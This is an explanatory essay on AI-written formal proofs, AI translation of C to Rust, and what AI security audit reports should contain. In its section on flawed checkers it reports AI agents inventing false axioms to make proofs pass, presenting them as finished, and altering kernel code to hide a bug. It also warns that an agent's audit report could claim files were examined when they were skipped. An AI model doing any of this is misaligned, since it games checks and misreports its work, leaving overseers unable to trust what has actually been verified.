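Within about a year, AI has greatly reduced the effort this work takes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) gave language models specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., May 2026) introduced about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust and tested how often models could prove a given solution correct. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) had a proof for every problem, all written by Claude Opus 5.5.

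| Source | Tool | Task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Write program and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Write program and proof | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Write program and proof | 27% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Prove a given program, one attempt | 14% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Verus | The 50 problems with the longest proofs, ten attempts | 98% |
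| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | All problems, up to 40 attempts per theorem | 100% |

Much of the improvement comes from letting the model read the checker's error messages and try again. Of the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus answers had been public since May, so it may have seen some of them in training, but no Lean proofs of these problems existed. The Lean run produced 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792, at a median of $1.20 each. Smaller models have improved too. In a ten-theorem sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten for about 50 cents each.

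Results on other Lean benchmarks are lower or more mixed. On VERINA, a set of 189 small tasks, the agents in *P³* (2026) reached 74.6%, although *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a score of 96.8% that the company Harmonic announced in 2025. On CLEVER, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 54.0% on the correctness proofs alone. The systems used different models and budgets, so these scores are weak evidence of which benchmark is hardest.

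Contest problems are single short programs, but AI has also helped verify a much larger one, the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly with Claude agents writing the proofs. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, not counting rented computers and the time of two researchers. The result is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents ran for at least 2,153 hours, but anyone can rebuild and check the whole development in 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

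The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types the Unix command `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. For this to be true, the kernel must have no buffer overflows, uses of freed memory or many other mistakes, even when running on several processor cores at once and across power failures. The theorem is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

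Attempting the proof also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, the kernel failed to clear the processor's store of recently fetched instructions when it started a new program, so a process could run instructions left over from an earlier one.

The researchers designed the overall approach and wrote 6,058 prompts, and they found the agents poor at inventing useful abstractions. When the file-system proofs became unmanageable, for instance, the researchers had to make the agents reason about files and directories instead of raw disk blocks. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early report on using Claude for proofs, had similarly found that Claude needed a human project manager.

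AI has also verified code that many people use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verified curve25519-dalek, an encryption library in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $467. Three people had earlier spent five months on the same library. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers gave it the library's main specifications, a collection of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things. The same system verified chacha20, another encryption library, in 15 minutes for $4.14, after people had written the specification.

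### What Fermat's Last Theorem has and a program lacks

AI can now write proofs far longer than the one for xv6. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote, in 11 days, a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

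Mathematicians had agreed on how to state Fermat's theorem long before the agents proved it. It fits on one line, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the statement already in Lean's public library of mathematics. No library contains an agreed statement that curl is secure, so somebody would have to write one. For xv6, the statement about the screen and the models of memory and devices take 4,627 lines of definitions, and the model of the processor takes another 21,212. A reader has to understand or trust these definitions to know what the proof certifies, but not the surrounding 1.6 million lines.

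### Specifications that ask for too little

A verifier can accept a program whose specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve small programming tasks with an existing Dafny-based method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checks by default that such a program terminates and stays within array bounds, so the proofs gave some assurance of memory safety. But they didn't show that the programs gave correct answers.

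A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets that requirement. In the team's system, every accepted program had a postcondition tied to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of them failed hidden tests.

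Experts make such mistakes too. Xie and colleagues had people review the specifications in their benchmark, then tested them on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 specifications that accepted at least one. The specification for one search function allowed the outputs −9 and −8, although the function should return two positions in a list, or −1 for both if the value isn't there.

Preconditions can hide a vulnerability even more easily. Suppose an AI is asked to verify the original `echo` and adds the precondition that the message contains at least as many bytes as its length byte specifies. The vulnerable code then has a valid proof. A proof covering the whole server would fail where the server passes network messages to `echo`, because nothing there guarantees the precondition, but if the proof covers only `echo`, nobody may notice the problem.

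Something similar happened during the xv6 project. For a time, the theorem about surviving a power failure assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about the files that were on the disk when the power failed. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

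### Hardware and code that the proof leaves out

In 2013 researchers proved that seL4 controls the flow of information between programs. Five years later, Spectre was publicly disclosed. It attacks processors that predict what a program will do next and start executing it early. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor access secret data, then infer the secret by timing later memory accesses. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) counts this as a violation of the property proved for seL4. The theorem is still true, because the proof covered only information passed through stored data, not through timing. But a user who relied on it to protect secrets could still have them stolen.

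Researchers can test a hardware model, though they can't prove that it matches every machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, and some of them also on a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their model. For example, their model of the disk completed requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to correct the model and then the proof. They also found a mistake in the official RISC-V processor model they had started from.

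Unproved software around a proved core can also fail. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers, compared the results and reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Some were in CompCert, but in parts that its proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case where its proved optimisation steps produced wrong code.

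A newer test had much the same result. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for data smaller than one gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, for which nobody had proved anything.

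A 156-byte archive that gives a false length, much like the message to `echo`, is enough to trigger either bug. The main theorem wouldn't have helped even if it had covered the archive code, because it concerns only data that the library compressed itself, and an attacker can send any data. Lean's type system, rather than that theorem, kept the rest of the code free of memory errors.

### Flawed checkers and invented assumptions

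Kernels are small, but they can still have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq.

Bugs in the tools around a kernel can also let a false proof pass. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short false proof that Lean had marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely high position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. An optional command called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code. This made it possible to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

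The kernel had worked correctly, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions revealed the extra one. The Lean team has since fixed the mistake. The real proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, and Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses more.

AI agents sometimes add their own assumptions. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proof work for curve25519-dalek. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on *axioms* (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had invented. Ten of these were false for some inputs. One in effect assumed that any bytes are the correct encoding of any point on the curve. The instructions forbade new axioms, but no program enforced the rule.

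A program had enforced only one rule, a ban on changing the specification, and that rule held throughout. The researchers then added automatic checks for invented axioms and for proofs that break other parts of the library. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been capable of doing the work honestly. In the xv6 project, an agent that couldn't prove a file-system function changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that covered up a bug it hadn't recognised.

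People have made this mistake too. Böhme cites an invalid axiom in CompCert that could have made it compile programs incorrectly. But unproved assumptions are easier to guard against than the other ways a proof can mislead, because a proof assistant can list them automatically.

### Will proofs become routine?

De Moura expects people to rebuild the most important software, layer by layer, with proofs. He thinks proof was rare only because it was expensive, and that AI removes most of the expense. Engineers would spend their time on specifications, which could often be slow programs that are obviously correct. AI would then write a fast version and prove that both always give the same result. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but others report similar experiences. ImperialViolet found that several models could prove detailed properties of a decompression table in about 20 minutes,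 using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

The old objection that every change to the code breaks the proof now seems much less serious. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6, the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proofs, though one update took more than 12 hours. Some larger projects have also started. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, says it is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.

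Sceptics reply that writing the specification becomes the hard part. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on the use of formal verification. In Xie and colleagues' test, the best model wrote a correct program for 98% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57%. AI can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models received both the requirements and faulty code, they sometimes wrote specifications that failed to expose the fault because of the code.

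Reading a specification can also be hard. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

The 57% may rise quickly, as the scores for proofs did within five months. But models improved at proofs partly because a checker can identify every failed attempt, and no checker can detect that a specification omits something its users care about. Testing specifications with wrong outputs helps, as it did for Xie and colleagues, but it finds only the omissions somebody thought to test for.

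How much this matters depends on the property. "Never read outside a buffer" means the same thing in every program, so people can write the rule once and let AI do most of the remaining work. But "No customer can see another customer's orders" has to be defined for each application by someone who knows what "customer" and "order" mean there. Proofs of general rules could therefore become routine fairly soon for new code. Existing programs will probably take longer. Curl, for example, has about 27 times as much code as the xv6 kernel, and nobody designed it with proofs in mind.

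### Which flaws can people prove absent today?

People have already proved the absence of many kinds of flaw in real code, given the right specification and a model of the machine:

| Bug class | What people have to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside a buffer, using freed memory | Sizes of inputs and buffers | seL4, xv6 |
| Arithmetic overflow that crashes the program | Ranges of the inputs | The VeriContest programs |
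| Processor cores interfering with each other's data | How the cores share data | xv6 |
| Wrong results from an encryption algorithm | The algorithm's published definition | curve25519-dalek, chacha20 |
| Leaks between programs through stored data | Who may learn what | seL4 |
| Leaks through the time a calculation takes | Which operations can reveal a secret | HACL*, an encryption library |
| Granting access against the rules | The meaning of the rules | Cedar, Amazon's authorisation engine |

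Each of these proofs covers only the properties its makers chose. The proof for xv6 doesn't rule out one process learning another's data, and the one for curve25519-dalek doesn't cover timing. Proofs about timing also depend on a model of the processor, so an attack like Spectre can succeed despite them.

A proof can only partly rule out denial of service. It can show that a function always finishes, as the proof for `echo` does, but ruling out every way to exhaust a server's memory or time is much harder. The theorem for xv6 would still be true if the system never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich showed that it does by running it.

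## Does AI translation to memory-safe languages remove a class of flaws?

Developers don't need to write a specification to prove that a program follows one general rule, which is that it must never misuse memory. Rust is a programming language for the same kinds of work as C, and its compiler builds a program only if it can establish, with some help from run-time checks, that the program will follow this rule. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, because Rice's theorem rules out a check that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. AI can now translate large C programs into Rust within days or weeks, so projects could in principle get the same protection for their existing code.

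### How Rust prevents memory errors

In C, the programmer decides when to free a block of memory, and the language doesn't stop the program from using it afterwards:

```c
char *name = malloc(6);
strcpy(name, "alice");
char *user = name;       /* a second pointer to the same memory */
free(name);
printf("%s\n", user);    /* reads freed memory */
```

A C compiler accepts this code, at best with a warning. By the last line, the memory may already hold something else, possibly data that an attacker sent. The Rust version doesn't compile:

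```rust
let name = String::from("alice");
let user = &name;        // borrows the text
drop(name);              // error: `name` is still borrowed
println!("{user}");
```

Each value in Rust has exactly one *owner*, here the variable `name`, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference such as `user`, but only while the owner exists. Here `drop(name)` would free the text although the next line still uses it, so the compiler reports an error. At any one time, Rust allows either several references that can read a value or a single reference that can change it. This keeps one part of a program from resizing a list while another part reads it.

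The compiler usually can't know how large an index will be, so Rust checks array bounds while the program runs. Here is `echo` in Rust, with the original mistake left in:

```rust
fn echo(msg: &[u8], reply: &mut [u8]) -> usize {
    let length = msg[0] as usize;
    reply[..length].copy_from_slice(&msg[1..1 + length]);
    length
}
```

`msg` now carries its own length, so no caller can pass a wrong value for `received`. If a client sends "hello" with 255 in front, the function tries to read 255 bytes of text from a message that has only five. The bounds check fails and the program *panics*, or stops in a controlled way, so no stray bytes leave the server. But if the panic stops the whole server, anyone can shut it down with a six-byte message. The translation has then replaced a password leak with a denial of service, which is a great improvement but still a flaw.

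### The exact guarantee

According to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), if a Rust program compiles and neither it nor any of its dependencies contains code marked `unsafe`, it never accesses memory out of bounds or after freeing it, and its threads can't interfere with each other's data. Almost no program strictly meets this condition, because Rust's own standard library contains unsafe code. In practice, people trust that the library's developers got those parts right. Panics, endless loops and memory that is never freed all count as safe.

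The word `unsafe` marks a block in which the programmer may do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function. A mistake in the block can cause memory errors in code that looks safe. This happened in Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, after AI agents translated it to Rust in May 2026. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* summarises a bug report about a type called `PathString`, which kept a pointer to some text without telling the compiler what owned that memory. Code with no `unsafe` of its own could free the text and then read it through `PathString`.

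Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for such errors, can expose these mistakes but can't rule them out. According to its documentation, an error proves that the code is unsound, while a clean run covers only the executions tried. The difference between finding a flaw and showing that there is none therefore still applies to every unsafe block, though to much less code overall.

Calls into C are a common reason for using `unsafe`, and the compiler can't check how long a C library will keep a pointer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from a draft of the translation. The Rust code called a C library to close a connection, then freed memory that the library would still use a moment later. The draft compiled without warnings, but a second AI agent, which saw only the code change and had instructions to assume it was wrong, caught the mistake.

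The compiler can also be faulty. In 2015 a Rust developer reported a gap in the compiler's borrowing rules that lets safe code keep a reference to freed memory. Nearly nine years later, a joke project called cve-rs used the gap to produce buffer overflows without unsafe code. Triggering it takes very contrived code, so an honest programmer is unlikely to run into it.

### From C to safe Rust, step by step

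Mechanical translators such as C2Rust have existed for years and need no language model. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) points out that their output follows the C code so closely that it relies heavily on unsafe blocks. The translated code therefore gains little protection. Safe Rust requires information that C code doesn't record, such as whether a pointer owns or borrows its memory and whether it refers to one item or a whole array. The translator has to infer this. In 2024, Aymeric Fromherz and Jonathan Protzenko showed that fixed rules can do so for a restricted form of C, and translated the encryption library HACL* that way. For ordinary C, most recent systems use a language model.

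Intel's system, IDEAS, leaves as few decisions as possible to the model. Ordinary software first sorts the program's functions, data types and global variables so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The model then translates these items one by one, using each item's C code, the relevant Rust code written so far, and examples of how the rest of the C program uses the item. These examples can show, for instance, what a pointer declared as "pointer to anything" points to. Every Rust file begins with a line that forbids unsafe code, so if the model writes any, the compiler rejects it and the system tries again.

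IDEAS then adds a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust function, and runs the project's tests on the half-translated program. If a test fails, it translates the function again. The wrappers need unsafe code, but they disappear once everything is in Rust. *ENCRUST* (Sim and Cho, 2026) uses similar wrappers and then lets an agent work on the whole program, because some problems, such as global variables that any function may change, can't be solved one function at a time.

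Projects without good tests need another way to compare the original code with its translation. *RustAssure* (2025) uses symbolic testing, which runs both versions on symbols that stand for many inputs. Arvinte and Cornelius instead had Anthropic's Mythos write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches in a library's code, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The translator did as well with these tests as with expert-written ones.

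### What the translators have achieved

Intel's work is part of DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's, which would eliminate the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C programs. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million award to a team from four participating universities.

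The table compares two of Intel's results with the translation of Bun from Zig, a language that also leaves memory management to the programmer. It also includes urlx, a Rust reimplementation of curl.

| Translation | Original code | Unsafe code left | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS, 80 TRACTOR projects | 150 to 3,000 lines of C each | None | 75 projects pass all their tests |
| IDEAS, a command-line program for libgit2 | 112,000 lines of C | None | Not used during translation |
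| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 27,000 of 780,000 lines | Full test suite passes |
| urlx | About 180,000 lines of C | None outside the interface for C programs | 1,300 of curl's tests pass, 92 skipped, 25 excluded |

Some of the 75 projects have only one test, which makes them less impressive than they look, but the researchers chose them to exercise difficult uses of memory. Bun is by far the largest program in the table. Up to 64 agents at a time worked on it for 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000, and its test suite contains over a million checks on most platforms. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but the Rust version has been running inside Claude Code since June, so many people have used it.

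### Safe code that does the wrong thing

A translation has to support two claims. The first is that the new program has no memory errors. In safe Rust, the compiler checks this for every possible input, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The other claim is that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input the old one handles properly. Without a full proof of equivalence, people can only test a sample of those inputs. For inputs that made the old program misuse memory, the new one has to do something different, and somebody must decide what. When `echo` receives a false length, for example, it could ignore the message, send an error or panic. The tests for the 80 TRACTOR projects leave out such inputs, although an attacker would probably try them first.

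The libgit2 translation shows that code can be memory-safe and still behave incorrectly. It cost about $2,500, contained no unsafe code and compiled. The `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. In one place, the Rust code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so the result was always "different". Both kinds of comparison are memory-safe. The model had also left several file operations as empty stubs, which the compiler accepts. A developer working with an AI agent got `git blame` to give exactly the right output on one large repository after eight hours and another $6.50.

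Bun had good tests, but 19 known regressions still got through when it was translated from Zig to Rust. One involved a check that runs in both test and release versions in Zig, but only in test versions in Rust. The check contained a step the program needed, so the test version worked but the release version failed in some cases.

In another of Bun's regressions, Rust's bounds checks stopped the program from writing past the end of an array. The agents had copied the old mistake that made such a write possible. They had also left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit that limit and triggered the mistake. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had run without bounds checks and would have overwritten other data, but the Rust version panicked.

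### Two Rust versions of curl

The second Rust version of curl appeared in November 2026, a few months after urlx. Its developer reportedly spent $8,600, and AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) was amused and a little puzzled.

Stenberg first objects that writing the code once was never the hard part. Language models have trained on curl's code for years, and curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests, so the agents had something close to a perfect specification. That makes curl an unusually favourable case. Many older C programs would benefit more from translation but have few tests, or tests that check almost nothing.

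He also points out that the rewrite was out of date before it was finished. While the agents worked, the curl project fixed over 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the rewrite has none of those fixes. Agents could translate new changes as they arrive, since curl averages only about 11 a day. But somebody would still have to answer bug reports, decide what the program should do and keep it compatible with applications that depend on it.

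The curl project used to offer an optional component, written in Rust, that handled web traffic, and nearly all of curl's tests gave the same results with it. According to an earlier post on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers eventually removed it because no users were asking for it and hardly any developers knew both C and Rust well enough to finish the work.

Stenberg's last argument is that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented only 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. A Rust version would still have had the other 67. This is a fair estimate for a faithful translation, because an AI that copies a program's logic will copy its logical mistakes too. But the estimate gives every vulnerability equal weight, and most of curl's are of Low severity. The High-severity flaw found in September was a use-after-free, which safe Rust rules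 out, so Rust would probably remove well over 17% of the danger.

### How many flaws memory safety removes

Memory errors have caused most of the serious flaws in other large C and C++ programs. The Chrome team reported in 2020 that about 70% of the browser's high-severity security bugs were memory errors. In Android, they made up more than 70% of all vulnerabilities in 2019. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

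Google reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, the Android team had found one, or 0.2 per million lines. It was an overflow in unsafe code in an image library, and the team fixed it before release. One flaw is a small sample, but even the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had longer to find the flaws in the older code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, so a moderate amount of unsafe code evidently doesn't cancel the benefit.

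Android's improvement is weaker evidence for translation than it may seem, because Google got most of it by writing new code in Rust. Google left most of the old C and C++ in place, where people keep finding and fixing the remaining flaws. Other projects can reduce memory errors the same way, without translating anything. Translation should help most where old code still produces serious memory errors despite years of testing.

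Even a perfect translation leaves every flaw that doesn't involve memory. The wolfSSL forged-certificate flaw, for example, would work the same way in Rust. So would a login page that doesn't check the password, or an encryption routine whose running time reveals a key.

### What a rewrite can make worse

The two Rust versions of curl are so new and little used that even a spotless record would be weak evidence of their security. A better source is uutils, a Rust version of GNU coreutils, the basic Linux commands for copying, deleting and listing files. Human developers wrote it and did not present it as an AI translation, but they had the same task of replacing old C programs without changing what they do. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, adopted uutils in 2025 and paid the security firm Zellic to audit it. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues and 44 CVEs.

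None of the flaws the audit found was a memory error, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, whereas the C version had several memory errors in recent years. corrode adds that the audit may have missed some. The largest group of flaws involved a change between two steps. For example, the `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between those steps, another user could put a link there that pointed to the system's password file, and an administrator running `install` would overwrite the password file. This kind of mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust, because its most convenient functions look up a file by name every time, while C programmers tend to keep the file open and work with that. Ubuntu 26.04 therefore kept the C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

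Other flaws were differences in behavior from the original. The original treats `kill -1` as an incomplete command to send signal 1, because it names no program, but the Rust version stopped every program the user could reach. `nohup`, which keeps a command running after the user logs out, saved its output in a file that other users could read, while the original keeps that file private. In *uutils coreutils CVEs*, Funk (2026) reports that this `nohup` flaw was still present in a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04. Funk works on the competing C version and admits to perhaps overestimating the danger, but anyone can repeat the test with one command.

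A rewrite can also bring in code from many new sources. One commenter on Ubuntu's announcement counted 409 outside packages bundled with uutils and asked whether anybody had audited them, but the replies didn't settle the question.

### Hardening the old code instead

Projects can also leave the C code as it is and make its memory errors harder to exploit. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks with *guard pages*, areas of memory that no program may access. These pages kept the overflow in Android's image library from being exploitable, because it crashed the program instead of silently corrupting memory. Memory tagging goes further by giving each block a tag and each pointer to it a matching one. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, as they usually will after the program has freed the block, the processor reports an error.

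Hardening keeps all the behaviour that users depend on, including undocumented behaviour, so it avoids the problems that uutils and Bun had. But it doesn't remove the flaw. Some bad accesses go undetected, for example when an overflow stays inside one block or two tags happen to match, and an attacker may still be able to crash the program at will. Hardening is also useful for Rust programs, since most of them contain unsafe code or call C libraries.

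A single program can also combine the two approaches. Chrome's developers have replaced the parts that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Those parts constantly process data from untrusted sources, which makes memory errors in them especially dangerous. Their formats also have public standards and plenty of sample files, which make it much easier to check that the new version does the same job as the old one.

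## What should an AI security audit state before anyone relies on it?

When a Rust program without unsafe code compiles, its users don't have to trust its author to avoid memory errors. A maintainer who receives a working exploit from a stranger doesn't have to trust the stranger either, because the maintainer can run it to check. But a clean report gives its reader nothing to run. An auditor who spent a month on the server and one who never opened the files can both write "no vulnerabilities found", so the reader has to rely on the auditor's skill, effort and honesty.

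An AI agent's report can list every file as examined when the agent skipped half of them. Similarly, the agent that verified curve25519-dalek presented proofs as finished although they relied on axioms it had invented. Logs of an agent's actions are better evidence than its report, but they can't show how well it understood the files it opened.

### Why buyers underpay for care

Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $40,000 and is worth $60,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $2,000 and is worth nothing. If half the auditors are careful and buyers can't tell which, a clean report is worth $30,000 on average, and no sensible buyer will pay more. Careful auditors then lose $10,000 on every job, so they leave the market or stop being careful. As buyers notice, the price falls further. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using the example of used cars, where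 sellers know better than buyers which cars are bad.

Auditors who find flaws can more easily show that they did the work, because buyers can check the findings. An empty report makes it look as if the auditor did nothing, so auditors have a reason to pad their reports with trivial findings. Some buyers may prefer a careless auditor, for example if they need a clean report to show their customers.

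Buyers who want a careful audit can test the auditor by secretly planting a few flaws in the copy they send. They can also ask for a guarantee, under which the auditor pays a fixed sum for each vulnerability that someone later finds in the audited version. A careless auditor could not afford to offer this for long. But the contract would have to define a vulnerability precisely, or the two sides would argue over claims.

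### Certifying resistance to a stated attacker

Official schemes do not claim that a product has no vulnerabilities. An evaluation under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for products such as smart cards and firewalls, covers one version of a product in a stated configuration. The resulting certificate concerns attackers of a stated strength, rated Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High.

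A certified product can have vulnerabilities that its evaluators know about. According to *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, an evaluation at the level called AVA_VAN.2 gives assurance that the product resists attackers with Basic potential. If the evaluators notice a flaw that takes Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, they report it as a *residual vulnerability*. They needn't report flaws that only stronger attackers could exploit.

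Evaluators measure an attack's difficulty by adding up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points), with public information and ordinary tools, scores 10, the minimum for Enhanced-Basic. If a layman with an AI subscription can do the same in a day, both figures drop to 0 and the attack's rating falls to Basic. Even with its code unchanged, the product would then no longer resist the attackers named in its certificate.

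CSEC also has useful rules about searching for known vulnerabilities. Evaluators must name the databases they searched, and should list their search terms and criteria for dismissing results. They should search again if the final evaluation report comes 30 days or more after the search. Even 30 days is a long time now that a project like curl can publish 24 vulnerabilities in one day.

### What counts as a "known" vulnerability?

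The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products must "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and based on a risk assessment (Annex I, Part I, point 2(a)). The chapter on the bodies that assess products has applied since 11 June 2026.

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report *actively exploited* vulnerabilities, meaning those that an attacker has already used. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" of American practice. Manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The article has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers older products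 too. The Act's preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing, so an auditor's finding doesn't by itself trigger a report.

An *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. The Act doesn't define "known". Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch* (2026) summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, under which a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database such as the CVE list or prominently in reliable media. It may also be known if a researcher has reported it to the manufacturer or the manufacturer's own tests have revealed it. The Commission published its final guidance in July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

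Whether a device complies can depend on the date. Curl's High-severity flaw, for example, became public on 14 October 2026. If the duty had already applied, a manufacturer that hadn't heard of the private report could have sold a device containing the flaw on 13 October without breaking the rule. Selling the same device on 15 October would have broken it, provided that attackers could practically use the flaw in that device.

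Part II of the annex requires manufacturers to identify vulnerabilities and to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews", even though point 2(a), read literally, rewards them for not looking. When anyone can run an AI scan for a modest sum, a manufacturer that has never run one will struggle to argue that its tests are effective. Researchers and attackers will also run scans, and the manufacturer will hear about some of the results. In practice, "known" may therefore come to include any vulnerability an ordinary scan would reveal, although that reading goes beyond the text.

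A large scan can produce thousands of candidate flaws, as Shakevsky and colleagues' did, and it is unclear whether a manufacturer "knows" of a real flaw far down a list nobody has read. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers have a limited time to investigate but should act promptly. If a flaw turns up just before launch, they may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, according to *Product Risks Today* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' analysis of the final guidance. Cost alone doesn't justify leaving a known flaw in place. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, advises manufacturers to record the reasons for each decision, an owner and a review date. An audit report that explains why the auditor rejected each finding would supply much of that record.

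### What a usable report contains

By 27 July 2026 the EU had not officially cited any technical standard that would let manufacturers presume they comply with the Act. For now, auditors and their clients mostly have to decide for themselves what an audit report should contain.

An audit report should state how many times the audit was run and cover every run. AI audits are cheap enough for a supplier to repeat until one finds nothing. If each run has an 80% chance of reporting a particular flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one run in ten misses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The supplier could publish only that run without saying anything false. Registering the audit with an outsider beforehand, as drug companies register clinical trials, would make it harder to hide some of the runs.

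Here is a specimen for the imaginary server that contains the repaired `echo`:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The auditors found no way for the attacker described below to read other users' data or run code. Two suspicions remain open. |
| Version | Release 2.3 for Linux, with a checksum of the exact source code |
| Scope | The 14,200 lines of C that handle messages and logins |
| Attacker | Anyone who can send messages to the server, with or without an account, but who has no other access to the machine |
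| Flaws not sought | Denial of service, leaks through timing |
| Effort | 12 complete runs of one named model, for $1,900 in total, and 72 hours of fuzzing on 16 processor cores with AddressSanitizer. There were no other runs. |
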